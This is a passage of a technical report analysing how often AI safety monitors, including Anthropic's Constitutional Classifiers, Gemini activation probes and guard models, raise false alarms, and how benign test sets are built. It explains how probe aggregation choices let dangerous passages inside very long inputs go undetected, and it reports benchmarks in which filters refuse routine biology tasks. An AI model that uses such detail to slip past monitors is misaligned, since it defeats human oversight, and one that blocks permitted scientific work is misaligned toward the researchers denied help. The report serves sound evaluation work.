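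The true shares are probably much lower, because many of the extra exchanges belong to conversations with only two or three exchanges. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, found that over 60% of WildChat conversations and 67% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one message and one reply. Yan and colleagues give a mean of 1,993 tokens for the user's side of a WildChat exchange and a standard deviation of about 8,800, so a minority of very long messages probably accounts for much of the mean.

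Comparing conversation lengths across papers requires checking how each paper counts turns and which conversations it includes. Jin and colleagues count each message as a turn, so the median of 8 turns in their collection is four exchanges. Gemini conversations average 4.92 exchanges across all of ShareChat, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a mean of 11.2 exchanges and a median of 3 for the Gemini conversations it analysed.

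Conversations in people's private ChatGPT histories appear to be longer than those in WildChat. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their own ChatGPT records under European data-protection law and donate them. These conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges. The participants were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, but equally heavy users of WildChat averaged 2.6. WildChat therefore seems to understate how long conversations are, even among heavy users.

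Sessions with coding agents are far longer, because the agent performs many actions for each request. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The last column below assumes that a monitor checks every tool call, such as running a command or editing a file, and has an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly flagging each one.

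| Coding-agent sessions | User requests | Tool calls | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 25 | 1.2% |
| 90th percentile | 18 | 176 | 8.4% |
| 99th percentile | 137 | 1,438 | 51% |

The same monitor would have a session false-alarm rate of about 0.08% if it checked each exchange of an average WildChat conversation. WildChat conversations are also much shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens in total, whereas the median call to the model in Zhu and colleagues' sessions carried about 119,000 tokens of earlier context.

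People also write only some of the user messages a coding agent receives. *TraceDance* (2026) found that users wrote 75% of these messages in Claude Code sessions and only 31% in sessions with another agent, OpenClaw. The agents' own software generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled check-ins. A test that counts false alarms per user message would therefore count many messages that no user typed.

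Some of the newer agent logs include the full text. SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool, averaging about 13 prompts and 111 tool calls per session. About 1.6% of the tool calls run network commands, including nmap, which scans computers for open ports. Attackers and system administrators both use nmap, so the log contains natural hard negatives for a monitor that looks for hacking. The sample is skewed, however, because about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own code repository. It also omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, which could happen when a false alarm ends a task.

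The largest of these logs is *AgentLogs* (2026), with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular GitHub repositories. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined 20,574 sessions from part of SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories. All of these logs cover software work, so they can't show how a monitor handles long sessions with a toxicologist or a novelist.

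### Turning a log into a benign set

Turning a log into a benign set involves several choices, each of which can change the measured false-positive rate. The first is how to sample. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a study of agents that do more than users asked, began with 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. It kept only the 716 English sessions with Claude Code in which the agent had written all the code and was not known to have misbehaved. A random 100 of these would have included about 31 from a single repository, so the researchers took at most four from each repository. A monitor that reacted only to some harmless feature of that repository would flag about 31% of the random sample but at most 4% of the balanced one. Balancing makes the sample reflect the variety of projects better, but this particular log less well.

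The next step is to remove duplicates. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, probably submitted by scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson found bursts of templated requests, for jobs such as translation, in the later part of WildChat and left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Suppose a sample has 9,000 distinct conversations and 1,000 copies of one template, and the monitor wrongly flags 18 of the distinct ones (0.2%). The measured rate for the whole sample is 10.2% if the monitor also flags the template and 0.18% if it doesn't. Removing the copies gives a better estimate of how often the monitor wrongly flags people's conversations, but a company that serves automated customers would also need to know about any flags on the copies.

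Removing harmful conversations is harder, because the usual filters also remove harmless ones on sensitive subjects. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, along with those the assistant immediately refused. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong, but they would remove much of the material most likely to cause false alarms from a benign set.

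Suppose 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations concern drugs, weapons or hacking, and a monitor wrongly flags 10% of those and 0.05% of the rest. It raises about 15 false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. If a keyword filter first removes 80 of the 100, about seven false alarms remain and the rate falls to 0.07%. The monitor looks twice as good only because the filter removed most of its difficult cases. A filter that works much like the monitor would distort the rate even more, since it would tend to remove the conversations the monitor wrongly flags.

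Leaving the log unfiltered causes the opposite error, because the measured false-positive rate then includes correct flags on harmful conversations and is really an overall flag rate. If a set of 10,000 conversations contains 50 harmful ones, and a monitor flags all 50 along with 10 harmless ones, its measured rate is 0.6% but its true false-positive rate is about 0.1%. A better monitor with a true rate of 0.01% would still measure 0.51%, so a tenfold reduction in false alarms would look like a reduction of about 15%.

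Existing toxicity labels are a poor way to find the harmful items. Of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 62% contained sexual content. For a monitor that looks for help with biological weapons, nearly all of those are harmless and belong in the benign set. The tool also misses much harmful content. Zheng and colleagues compiled a small test from messages that one version of the tool had not flagged. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, the next version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71.

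Testers can make the correction with less reading by running the monitor first and having people read only the conversations it flags. In the example above, they would read 60 conversations instead of 10,000. Removing the 50 harmful ones leaves 10 false alarms among 9,950 conversations, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. But the result then depends on a few judgements. The rate falls to 0.06% if readers wrongly accept four of the ten false alarms as correct flags, and rises to 0.15% if they wrongly clear five of the 50 harmful conversations. Readers who know that the monitor flagged every conversation they see may be too ready to agree with it, so testers should mix in some that it did not flag.

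The readers also need a precise definition of harm. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, and the two agreed on only 62% of the sample. Yan and colleagues got substantial agreement on the simpler question of what a message was about. Judging whether a chemistry question is dangerous is probably more like judging whether a task was completed.

The last step is to group the set by length and topic, because a single average can hide a high rate in a small group. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of short sessions and 2% of sessions longer than 20 exchanges. If 1% of the log's sessions are that long, the overall rate is 0.12%. If 20% of a product's sessions are that long, its overall rate would be 0.48%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate on long sessions is below 1% requires about 300 long sessions with no flags. A random sample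 would need about 30,000 conversations to contain that many. It is more practical to take every long session in the log, report their rate separately, and weight it by the product's own mix of lengths.

Selecting for quality can also remove sessions that change subject. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) selected 1,000 real dialogues in which the user spent four or more turns on one coherent task, and excluded sequences of unrelated questions. That suits its purpose of testing simulated users, but people often change subject. In Jin and colleagues' collection, completely new requests made up 12.5% of all user messages, or about one in six when opening messages are left out. The participants were paid and had ten minutes for each task, so the figure may differ in everyday use.

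### Substitutes for long sessions

The easiest way to make long conversations is to join short ones. Fifty LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations of two exchanges each make a session of 100 exchanges. Its sources are known, and it contains no private data that isn't already public. Testers can place a sensitive but harmless question anywhere in the session and see whether the monitor reacts differently after a change of subject.

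The joined session doesn't read much like a real one, though. The subject changes at every second exchange, and nothing later refers back to anything earlier. It is also about 29,000 tokens long, less than half the average Claude Code context at the end of a session, which *TraceDance* puts at about 62,000. These differences may bias the measured false-alarm rate in either direction. A real user's false alarms tend to cluster, but those in a joined session come from fifty unrelated conversations and are close to independent, which raises the session false-alarm rate and hides repeated interruptions. A monitor that adds up suspicious phrases, as Corll's session scorer does, would combine the odd remarks of up to fifty people as if one person had made them all. But a joined session never shows a single project moving gradually into sensitive subjects, where a monitor may make most of its mistakes.

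Simulated users can produce sessions that stay on one project. The digital bank Nubank uses them to screen new versions of its customer-service agent, and *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares them with real customers. The simulated conversations were moderately similar to the real ones, but the scores of four versions of the agent in simulation correlated strongly with their scores in production. Simulation may therefore be good enough to determine which of two monitors raises fewer false alarms, but it would not give a reliable false-alarm rate, because the simulated text differs from what real customers write. The simulator can also end a conversation at a turn limit, so testers who want long sessions would have to set that limit high.

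Training the simulator on real conversations doesn't fully solve this. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on different logs and gave them the same goals and the same assistant. A classifier could tell which log each simulated user had learned from, and measured assistant performance varied with the log. A benign set made this way would inherit the biases of the original log. It would also lack harmless but strange requests that were missing from both the log and the designers' scenarios.

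Private company traffic has the right lengths, subjects and users, but outsiders can rarely examine it. Hicke and Tomlinson studied 812,650 conversations from 11,905 Copilot users. They removed personal details automatically and reported only aggregates of more than 200 users. They could not release the data, so no one outside Microsoft can run a different monitor on those conversations or check which were harmless. Karnam and colleagues don't share their donated histories either, and will delete them within three years of the project's end. Health was the most common topic in those histories, followed by finance, so they contain much of the sensitive but harmless material that public logs tend to lack.

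Removing private content from a log before publication makes it less useful for testing monitors. Zhu and colleagues dropped all the prompts and tool text from their coding sessions and kept only lengths, timings and token counts, so no monitor that reads text can run on them. Lighter redaction changes what the monitor reads. Suh and Chang found placeholders for names and other details in 28% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and 50% of ShareChat's. A deleted web address might have triggered a false alarm or shown that a request was innocent. Companies could avoid the problem without releasing any user's text by running the test on their own traffic and publishing the number of harmless sessions and false alarms for each range of session lengths.

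## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers measured on user traffic

Anthropic has published figures from its own traffic for Constitutional Classifiers, a safety monitor that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of conversations, and its 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of queries. Both figures suggest that false alarms are rare for the average user. But they measure different things, and neither gives the false-alarm rate for chemists and biologists or for long conversations.

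### The 2025 system

Constitutional Classifiers are named after their "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write example requests and answers for each kind of content, then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

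The permitted list covers harmless chemistry, everyday requests such as gardening advice, and requests that are harmful in unrelated ways, such as making a fake ID. Classifiers trained without these examples stopped far fewer attacks at the same false-alarm limit. In early experiments, when one version of the classifier flagged a harmless topic too often, the team added that topic to the list for the next version, which reduced false alarms.

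Sharma and colleagues give figures on Claude.ai traffic for three versions:

| Version | Weapons covered | Result on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 44% refused |
| Improved version | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | About 1.74% false positives |
| Improved version | Chemical only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

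The team built the prototype for a contest in which outsiders tried to defeat it, and prioritized resistance to attack above everything else. Nearly all of its refusals must have been false alarms. Even if one request in 1,000 had been dangerous and the prototype had blocked every one, only about 0.2% of its refusals would have been correct. A longer list of permitted content, new thresholds and more varied training data reduced the rate to 1.74%. The often-quoted figure of 0.38 points is for the version with the narrowest scope.

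### The test on 5,000 conversations

Sharma and colleagues tested that version on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying Claude.ai users. They compared how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, which amounts to 19 extra refusals. Anthropic described the increase as not statistically significant in its announcement of the system.

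That means chance alone could plausibly have produced a difference this large, though the classifiers may still have had an effect. If Claude refused 1.5% of the conversations without them, treating the two refusal rates as separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of about −0.1 to +0.9 percentage points. An increase of twice the reported size would then fit the data as well as no increase.

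The significance test may also have been the wrong one. The published error bars use the standard formula for a single proportion, which ignores that both rates come from the same conversations. In a separate test on chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues ran the classifiers on replies that Claude had already written. If they did the same here, the classifiers could only add refusals, so all 19 extra refusals came from the classifiers and the increase is real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If Claude instead wrote new replies for each half of the comparison, some refusals would have differed by chance, and the original test makes more sense.

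The increase isn't quite a false-positive rate either. Sharma and colleagues don't report checking whether the 19 conversations were harmless. The increase also leaves out wrongful flags on requests that Claude refused anyway.

### Two-stage screening

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the successor, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe on the model's internal activity scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic goes that far. (The 10% mentioned earlier belongs to a previous two-stage version, which used a small classifier instead of a probe as its first stage.) For these exchanges, the system combines both scores:

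final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are logits, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance of harm and negative numbers mean the exchange is probably harmless. Suppose the threshold is 0, the probe gives a harmless exchange +3 and the classifier gives it −5. The final score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so the exchange passes. With 5.5% of traffic escalated and 0.05% flagged, about one escalation in 110 leads to a flag.

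A second check removes false alarms only if the two monitors make different mistakes. On a collection of attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier than between those of two ordinary classifiers. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a weak first stage followed by a strong second one sometimes did slightly better than the strong one alone. They think the weak stage cleared many harmless inputs that the strong one would have flagged.

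### Averaging scores over neighbouring tokens

The probe produces a score at every token, and a flag at any point blocks the rest of the reply. Replies in a 2025 sample of Claude.ai traffic averaged about 600 tokens, so a probe that reacted to single tokens would have hundreds of chances to make a mistake. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained it on averages over 16 consecutive tokens:

smoothed score at token t = (score at t + score at t−1 + … + score at t−15) / 16

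If one token in a harmless reply scores +8 and the 15 tokens before it score −4 each, the average is (8 − 60) / 16 = −3.25. This is below a threshold of 0, so the reply is not flagged. A dangerous passage that scores +2 on all 16 tokens averages +2 and is flagged.

In live use, the system replaces this window with a running average, which needs only one stored number:

new average = α × new score + (1 − α) × old average

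A smaller α reduces the effect of a single spike. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the value of α for the production system, but the earlier study used 0.5.

Training also penalises the probe most heavily for the tokens with the highest danger scores. A confident mistake on one token of a harmless exchange therefore brings a large penalty, even if the probe scores every other token correctly. To test these choices, the team set every version of the probe to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many attacks got through. The version with both smoothing and the heavier penalty let the fewest through. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse.

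Smoothing doesn't remove the effect of length, because a longer text still has more places where the average might exceed the threshold. Taking one average over the whole text would avoid this, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes that average this way do worse on long inputs, where a short dangerous passage barely changes the average.

### The measurement on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues measured the successor in a shadow deployment, in which a company runs a monitor on real traffic and records its flags without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries in Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A month of traffic is a very large sample, so chance affects this rate far less than it did the rate from 5,000 conversations.

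Users behave differently when a monitor can block them. A blocked user may rephrase the question and trigger another flag, or may give up. In a shadow deployment, the same user sees no refusal and continues, and the monitor may flag the conversation again at the next message. The live rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.05%. It is also not entirely clear whether Cunningham and colleagues are reporting a shadow rate or a live one, since an appendix attributes the production figures to the first week after deployment.

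They compare four systems, all covering the full range of weapons. The first is the 2025 design, rebuilt with newer training.

| System | Share of production queries refused | Threshold set at 0.1% on WildChat? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 0.073% | Yes | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | Yes | 150 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 0.036% | Second stage only | 27.8 |
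| Two stages, probe first (final system) | 0.050% | Not stated | 3.5 |

The final system flags about 40% more queries than the two-stage version before it. But it uses about an eighth as much compute, and paid attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often.

### One threshold, two rates

The two systems whose thresholds corresponded to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. The two-stage version is harder to compare because its second stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat if it checked everything, but it checks only what the first stage sends it.

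A monitor's flag rate depends on what people ask as well as on its threshold. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of exchanges about sensitive science and 0.01% of all others. It would flag about 0.1% of a log in which 9% of exchanges concern sensitive science, but only about 0.04% of a company's traffic if 3% of exchanges there do.

WildChat comes from a free public chatbot, so it probably also contains more real misuse and deliberate testing than ordinary Claude traffic. Some of the flags behind its 0.1% rate may therefore be correct. Its original replies come from OpenAI's models, and a monitor that reads replies may score Claude's differently.

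Inputs on Claude.ai are also longer. They averaged 19,323 tokens in Sharma and colleagues' sample of 1,000 exchanges, several times the average length of an entire WildChat conversation. Other things being equal, longer inputs should produce more false alarms, but the production rates are lower, so differences in subject or in the amount of misuse must outweigh any effect of length.

Sharma and colleagues used a looser and more complicated rule to set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version. They allowed the system to raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, with a ceiling of 5% on single-turn WildChat queries. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks. The higher allowance for OR-Bench makes sense because its prompts are designed to look dangerous.

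### Correct flags within the 0.05%

Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* calls the same figure a false positive rate. The study itself, however, reports a flag rate on all traffic, which includes correct flags.

A flag rate of 0.05% is 50 flags per 100,000 queries. The table shows how the false-positive rate and precision depend on how many of those 50 flags are correct.

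| Correct flags among the 50 | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.040% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.010% | 80% |

All three rows fit the published figure, and Anthropic gives no estimate of real misuse that would rule any of them out. The false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but the precision could be almost anything. The post's wording is roughly right only if nearly all the flags are false positives. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic, but even a negligible fraction could account for much of the 0.05% that was flagged.

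Reviewers could resolve most of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of flagged exchanges. If they found that 150 of 200 flags were false, the false-positive rate would be about 0.038%, with a sampling error of only about 0.003 percentage points either way.

The reviewers would need to decide which definition of a correct flag to use. Sharma and colleagues instructed the input classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. Flagging a novelist for teaching Claude an invented language would be correct under that rule, but most people would call it a false alarm.

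### From 0.38% to 0.05%

The post also describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but this compares a flag rate with an increase in refusals. The original system's 0.38-point increase came from a monitor for chemical weapons only and excluded requests that Claude refused anyway. The new system's 0.05% rate came from a monitor with a wider scope and counts every flag.

The units also differ, because Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues report a share of queries. If false alarms were independent, a flag rate of 0.05% per query would affect 0.3% of conversations with six exchanges, the average length in the ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, and 0.4% of conversations with eight. If the 2025 test counted a refusal anywhere in a conversation, the change of unit alone could explain the whole apparent improvement.

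The rebuilt 2025 design is a fairer baseline because Cunningham and colleagues report its refusal rate on production traffic in the same terms. The rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. This comparison is still imperfect because the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the attack tests, and users of different models may ask for different things. The drop would be 97% if measured against the 1.74% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their improved version covering the full range of weapons.

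### Scientists in the average

Most Claude users never ask about toxins or pathogens, so an average over all traffic mostly reflects people who are unlikely to trigger the monitor. If researchers in chemistry and biology sent 0.5% of queries and the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of theirs, those false alarms would add only 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate, half of the published 0.05%. But a researcher who sent 20 queries would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent.

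The 2025 system did flag chemistry far more often than ordinary conversation. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on exam questions and on WildChat conversations about chemistry:

| Material | Flagged or blocked |
|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions (graduate level) | 26.05% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4%, beyond the 3.6% that Claude refused itself |

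The WildChat figure is nine times the increase on general traffic. Some of the WildChat blocks may have been correct, because the selection prompt tested only whether conversations concerned chemistry, not whether they were harmless. The exam questions don't have this problem. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on them, so Sharma and colleagues expect the rate to fall as models improve.

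Cunningham and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the successor, but they report that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers it was tested against. The second stage presumably clears some of these requests, but the probe still accounts for 55% of the final score.

Outside tests of later Claude models found high refusal rates on biology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, such as designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenom. They ran each task three times on each of 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could reason about the task. The tasks are hard negatives,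 full of words such as "pathogen", and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal system would accept all of them.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote protein-design prompts in sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or a tightly regulated organism. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the other services. Changing the standing instructions moved the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models in that check. This suggests that a fixed filter was responsible, since a model's own refusals would probably vary more with its instructions.

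Neither benchmark tested Sonnet 4.5 or identified which of Anthropic's filters had blocked a request, so their results can't be used to correct the 0.05% figure. But they are compatible with it, because the benchmark tasks may be a tiny share of all queries.

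## Google's Gemini probes on very long inputs

Anthropic's traffic figures average over inputs of every length, so they don't show how length affects false alarms. Google DeepMind tested this by comparing short coding requests with similar requests surrounded by up to a million tokens of code. The effect depended mostly on how the monitor combined its scores for individual tokens. One design flagged none of the long harmless inputs, and another flagged 82%.

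### Training on short prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the model's internal activity at one layer, about halfway through the model. This takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have Gemini classify the same input. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because many closely resemble legitimate security work, and some resemble ordinary programming.

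Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, but Google's team trained almost all its probes on short prompts. Training a probe requires the model's internal activity at every token, and for inputs that long, the data don't fit in the memory of Google's AI chips. The team did train one probe on long inputs, which took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. It also ran an automated search that tried about 2,500 probe designs, and training each of them on long inputs would have taken far more resources. The team therefore looked for a design that would work on long inputs after training only on short ones.

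### The four harmless test sets

The largest set has 33,132 ordinary short prompts, all about coding. The team trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, after removing personal details.

A smaller set contains short security questions that resemble attacks. Security experts chose and labelled them. Examples include requests to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and to check code for vulnerabilities.

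The multi-turn set consists of synthetic security conversations that imitate attacks in which the user starts innocently and reveals a harmful aim over several turns, except that here the aim never appears. The team made its training examples by joining single-turn conversations. The published false-positive rates on this set are all multiples of 1/61, which implies that the test had only 61 conversations. Seven false alarms give a rate of 11.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 22%.

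The long set has 812 coding prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, nearly eight times the median context of a model call in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded. Google's researchers built these prompts from requests in the short coding set. They had Gemini recall public code repositories on related subjects, then added code from the permissively licensed ones before or after each request until the prompt was nearly full. Comparing the short and long sets shows how the added code affects the false-positive rate. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because some of the added code may look suspicious.

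A prompt of this kind is one request with a huge amount of reference material. A human conversation of the same length would contain hundreds of messages, including many replies from the model, and would change subject several times. It might also include jokes, personal troubles and questions that depend on something said much earlier. None of the four sets combines great length with harmless security questions, so the tests don't cover someone who spends a week using Gemini to look for weaknesses in their employer's network.

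### How a probe combines its token scores

A probe scores every token and then has to combine the scores into one verdict. Kramár and colleagues compared several methods:

- **Mean:** the probe averages all the scores.
- **Maximum:** the probe takes the highest score. Their MultiMax design does this separately for ten learned scorers and adds the results.
- **Attention:** the probe takes a weighted average, having learned in training which tokens deserve more weight.
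- **Windows:** the probe averages each short run of neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used ordinary averages for this, whereas Kramár and colleagues used attention-weighted averages over ten tokens.

Suppose harmless tokens score −4 on average and dangerous tokens score +6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors on different tokens are independent. The probe flags any input whose final score is above 0. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each dangerous token 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. The table shows typical final scores for harmless inputs and for inputs containing a 500-token dangerous passage.

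| Method | Harmless, 1,000 tokens | Harmless, 900,000 tokens | Dangerous passage in 1,000 tokens | Dangerous passage in 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| Attention | −4.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 | −0.4 |
| Maximum | −0.8 | +0.8 | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| Windows of ten | −3.1 | −2.5 | +6.8 | +6.8 |

The maximum score rises with length because each extra token is another chance of an unusually high score. A harmless token has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of scoring above 0, so a harmless input of 1,000 tokens has a 3% chance of causing a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to cause one. The mean has the opposite problem, since harmless text pulls it down even when the input contains a dangerous passage. Attention only postpones this problem to longer inputs, because 899,500 harmless tokens together outweigh 500 dangerous ones, even when the dangerous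 ones are weighted heavily.

Windows, like the score smoothing in Anthropic's probe, limit the effect of one stray high score. But real errors tend to cluster. A harmless function with an alarming name may raise the scores of a whole line of code, so a window probe's false alarms can still increase with input length.

### False alarms and misses by design

The team trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate short prompts. It also used short prompts to set the thresholds. The table gives false-positive rates on the four harmless sets, the share of very long attack prompts that each monitor missed, and the overall error score.

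| Monitor | Ordinary coding | Short security | Multi-turn security | Long code | Long attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 7.0% | 4.9% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
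| MultiMax, 10 scorers | 0.3% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 scorers | 1.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Windows of ten tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Best design from automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

These results largely match the example. The mean probe raised fewer false alarms on long inputs than on short ones, but only because it flagged almost nothing, and it missed 99% of the attacks. The attention probe flagged no harmless long inputs and missed 88% of the attacks, although Kramár and colleagues describe it as triggering too often on long inputs.

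MultiMax caught nearly every long attack, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.3% on short coding prompts to 7.8% on long ones. With 20 scorers, the rate rose from 1.1% to 82.1%, probably because each scorer adds another maximum that grows with length, while the threshold stays at the level set on short prompts. Some MultiMax versions varied greatly between training runs, so the exact figure may be partly due to chance.

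The window probe's increase was much smaller, from 0.7% to 1.2%, and it missed only 3% of the long attacks. The team chose it for further experiments. The automated search found a design that did about equally well, but the search ranked candidates partly on long inputs, so its result is weaker evidence that training on short inputs is enough.

A probe that scored each conversation by its highest running average flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. This scoring method comes from earlier Anthropic work, but the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's production system, which uses a different training method and a second-stage classifier. Kramár and colleagues also tuned their training setup for larger probes, and on other datasets their simple linear probe did much worse than a standard version from earlier research.

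*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of detectors for false statements in model answers, also found that the advantage of maximum scoring over mean scoring grew with length. On one model, the lead in ranking accuracy rose from 8.1 points with a 256-token limit to 12.1 points with a 1,024-token limit. The prompts differed between the two settings, so length may not be the only cause.

### Weighting the errors

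Let O be the average false-positive rate on the two coding sets, H the average on the two security sets, and M the average share of attacks missed on five attack sets. The published scores match this formula:

overall error = (50 × O + 2 × H + 5 × M) / 57

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, O is 0.5%, H is 16.9% and M is 11.5%, which gives 2.04%. Kramár and colleagues chose the weights because attacks are rare and a company should almost never flag ordinary users. They consider occasional false alarms on harmless security prompts acceptable.

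One extra percentage point of false alarms on long code adds 0.44 points to the overall error, while an extra point on the multi-turn security conversations adds less than 0.02. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best overall score even though it flagged 12 of the 61 harmless security conversations. A security consultant would rank these monitors quite differently.

The team originally gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5. With that weighting, the window design flagged one of the 61 harmless security conversations instead of seven, and its false-positive rate on long code was 0.4% instead of 1.2%. But it also missed 39% of multi-turn attacks instead of 26%, and 10% of long attacks instead of 3%.

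The team also tried two-stage screening, as Anthropic does. It sent the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### Guard models with harmless documents added

Guard models are separate language models that read text and classify it as safe or unsafe. They don't follow a simple rule for combining token scores, so the effect of extra text is hard to predict without testing.

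*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged each query alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages added, as in a system that looks up documents before answering. The passages were harmless, so the correct verdict stayed the same.

On 6,795 harmful queries, the verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. On 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes made a correct verdict wrong. About five in every 100 harmless queries were therefore newly flagged, and nine were no longer flagged. She et al. suggest that encyclopedia text makes the guards more likely to judge any query "safe".

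These queries are hard negatives, so the guards already flagged many of them by mistake, and the false alarm rate had room to fall. On ordinary prompts, added text could raise the rate. A single passage caused most of the changes and adding more made little difference, so the guards seem to have reacted more to the presence of a document than to the length of the input.

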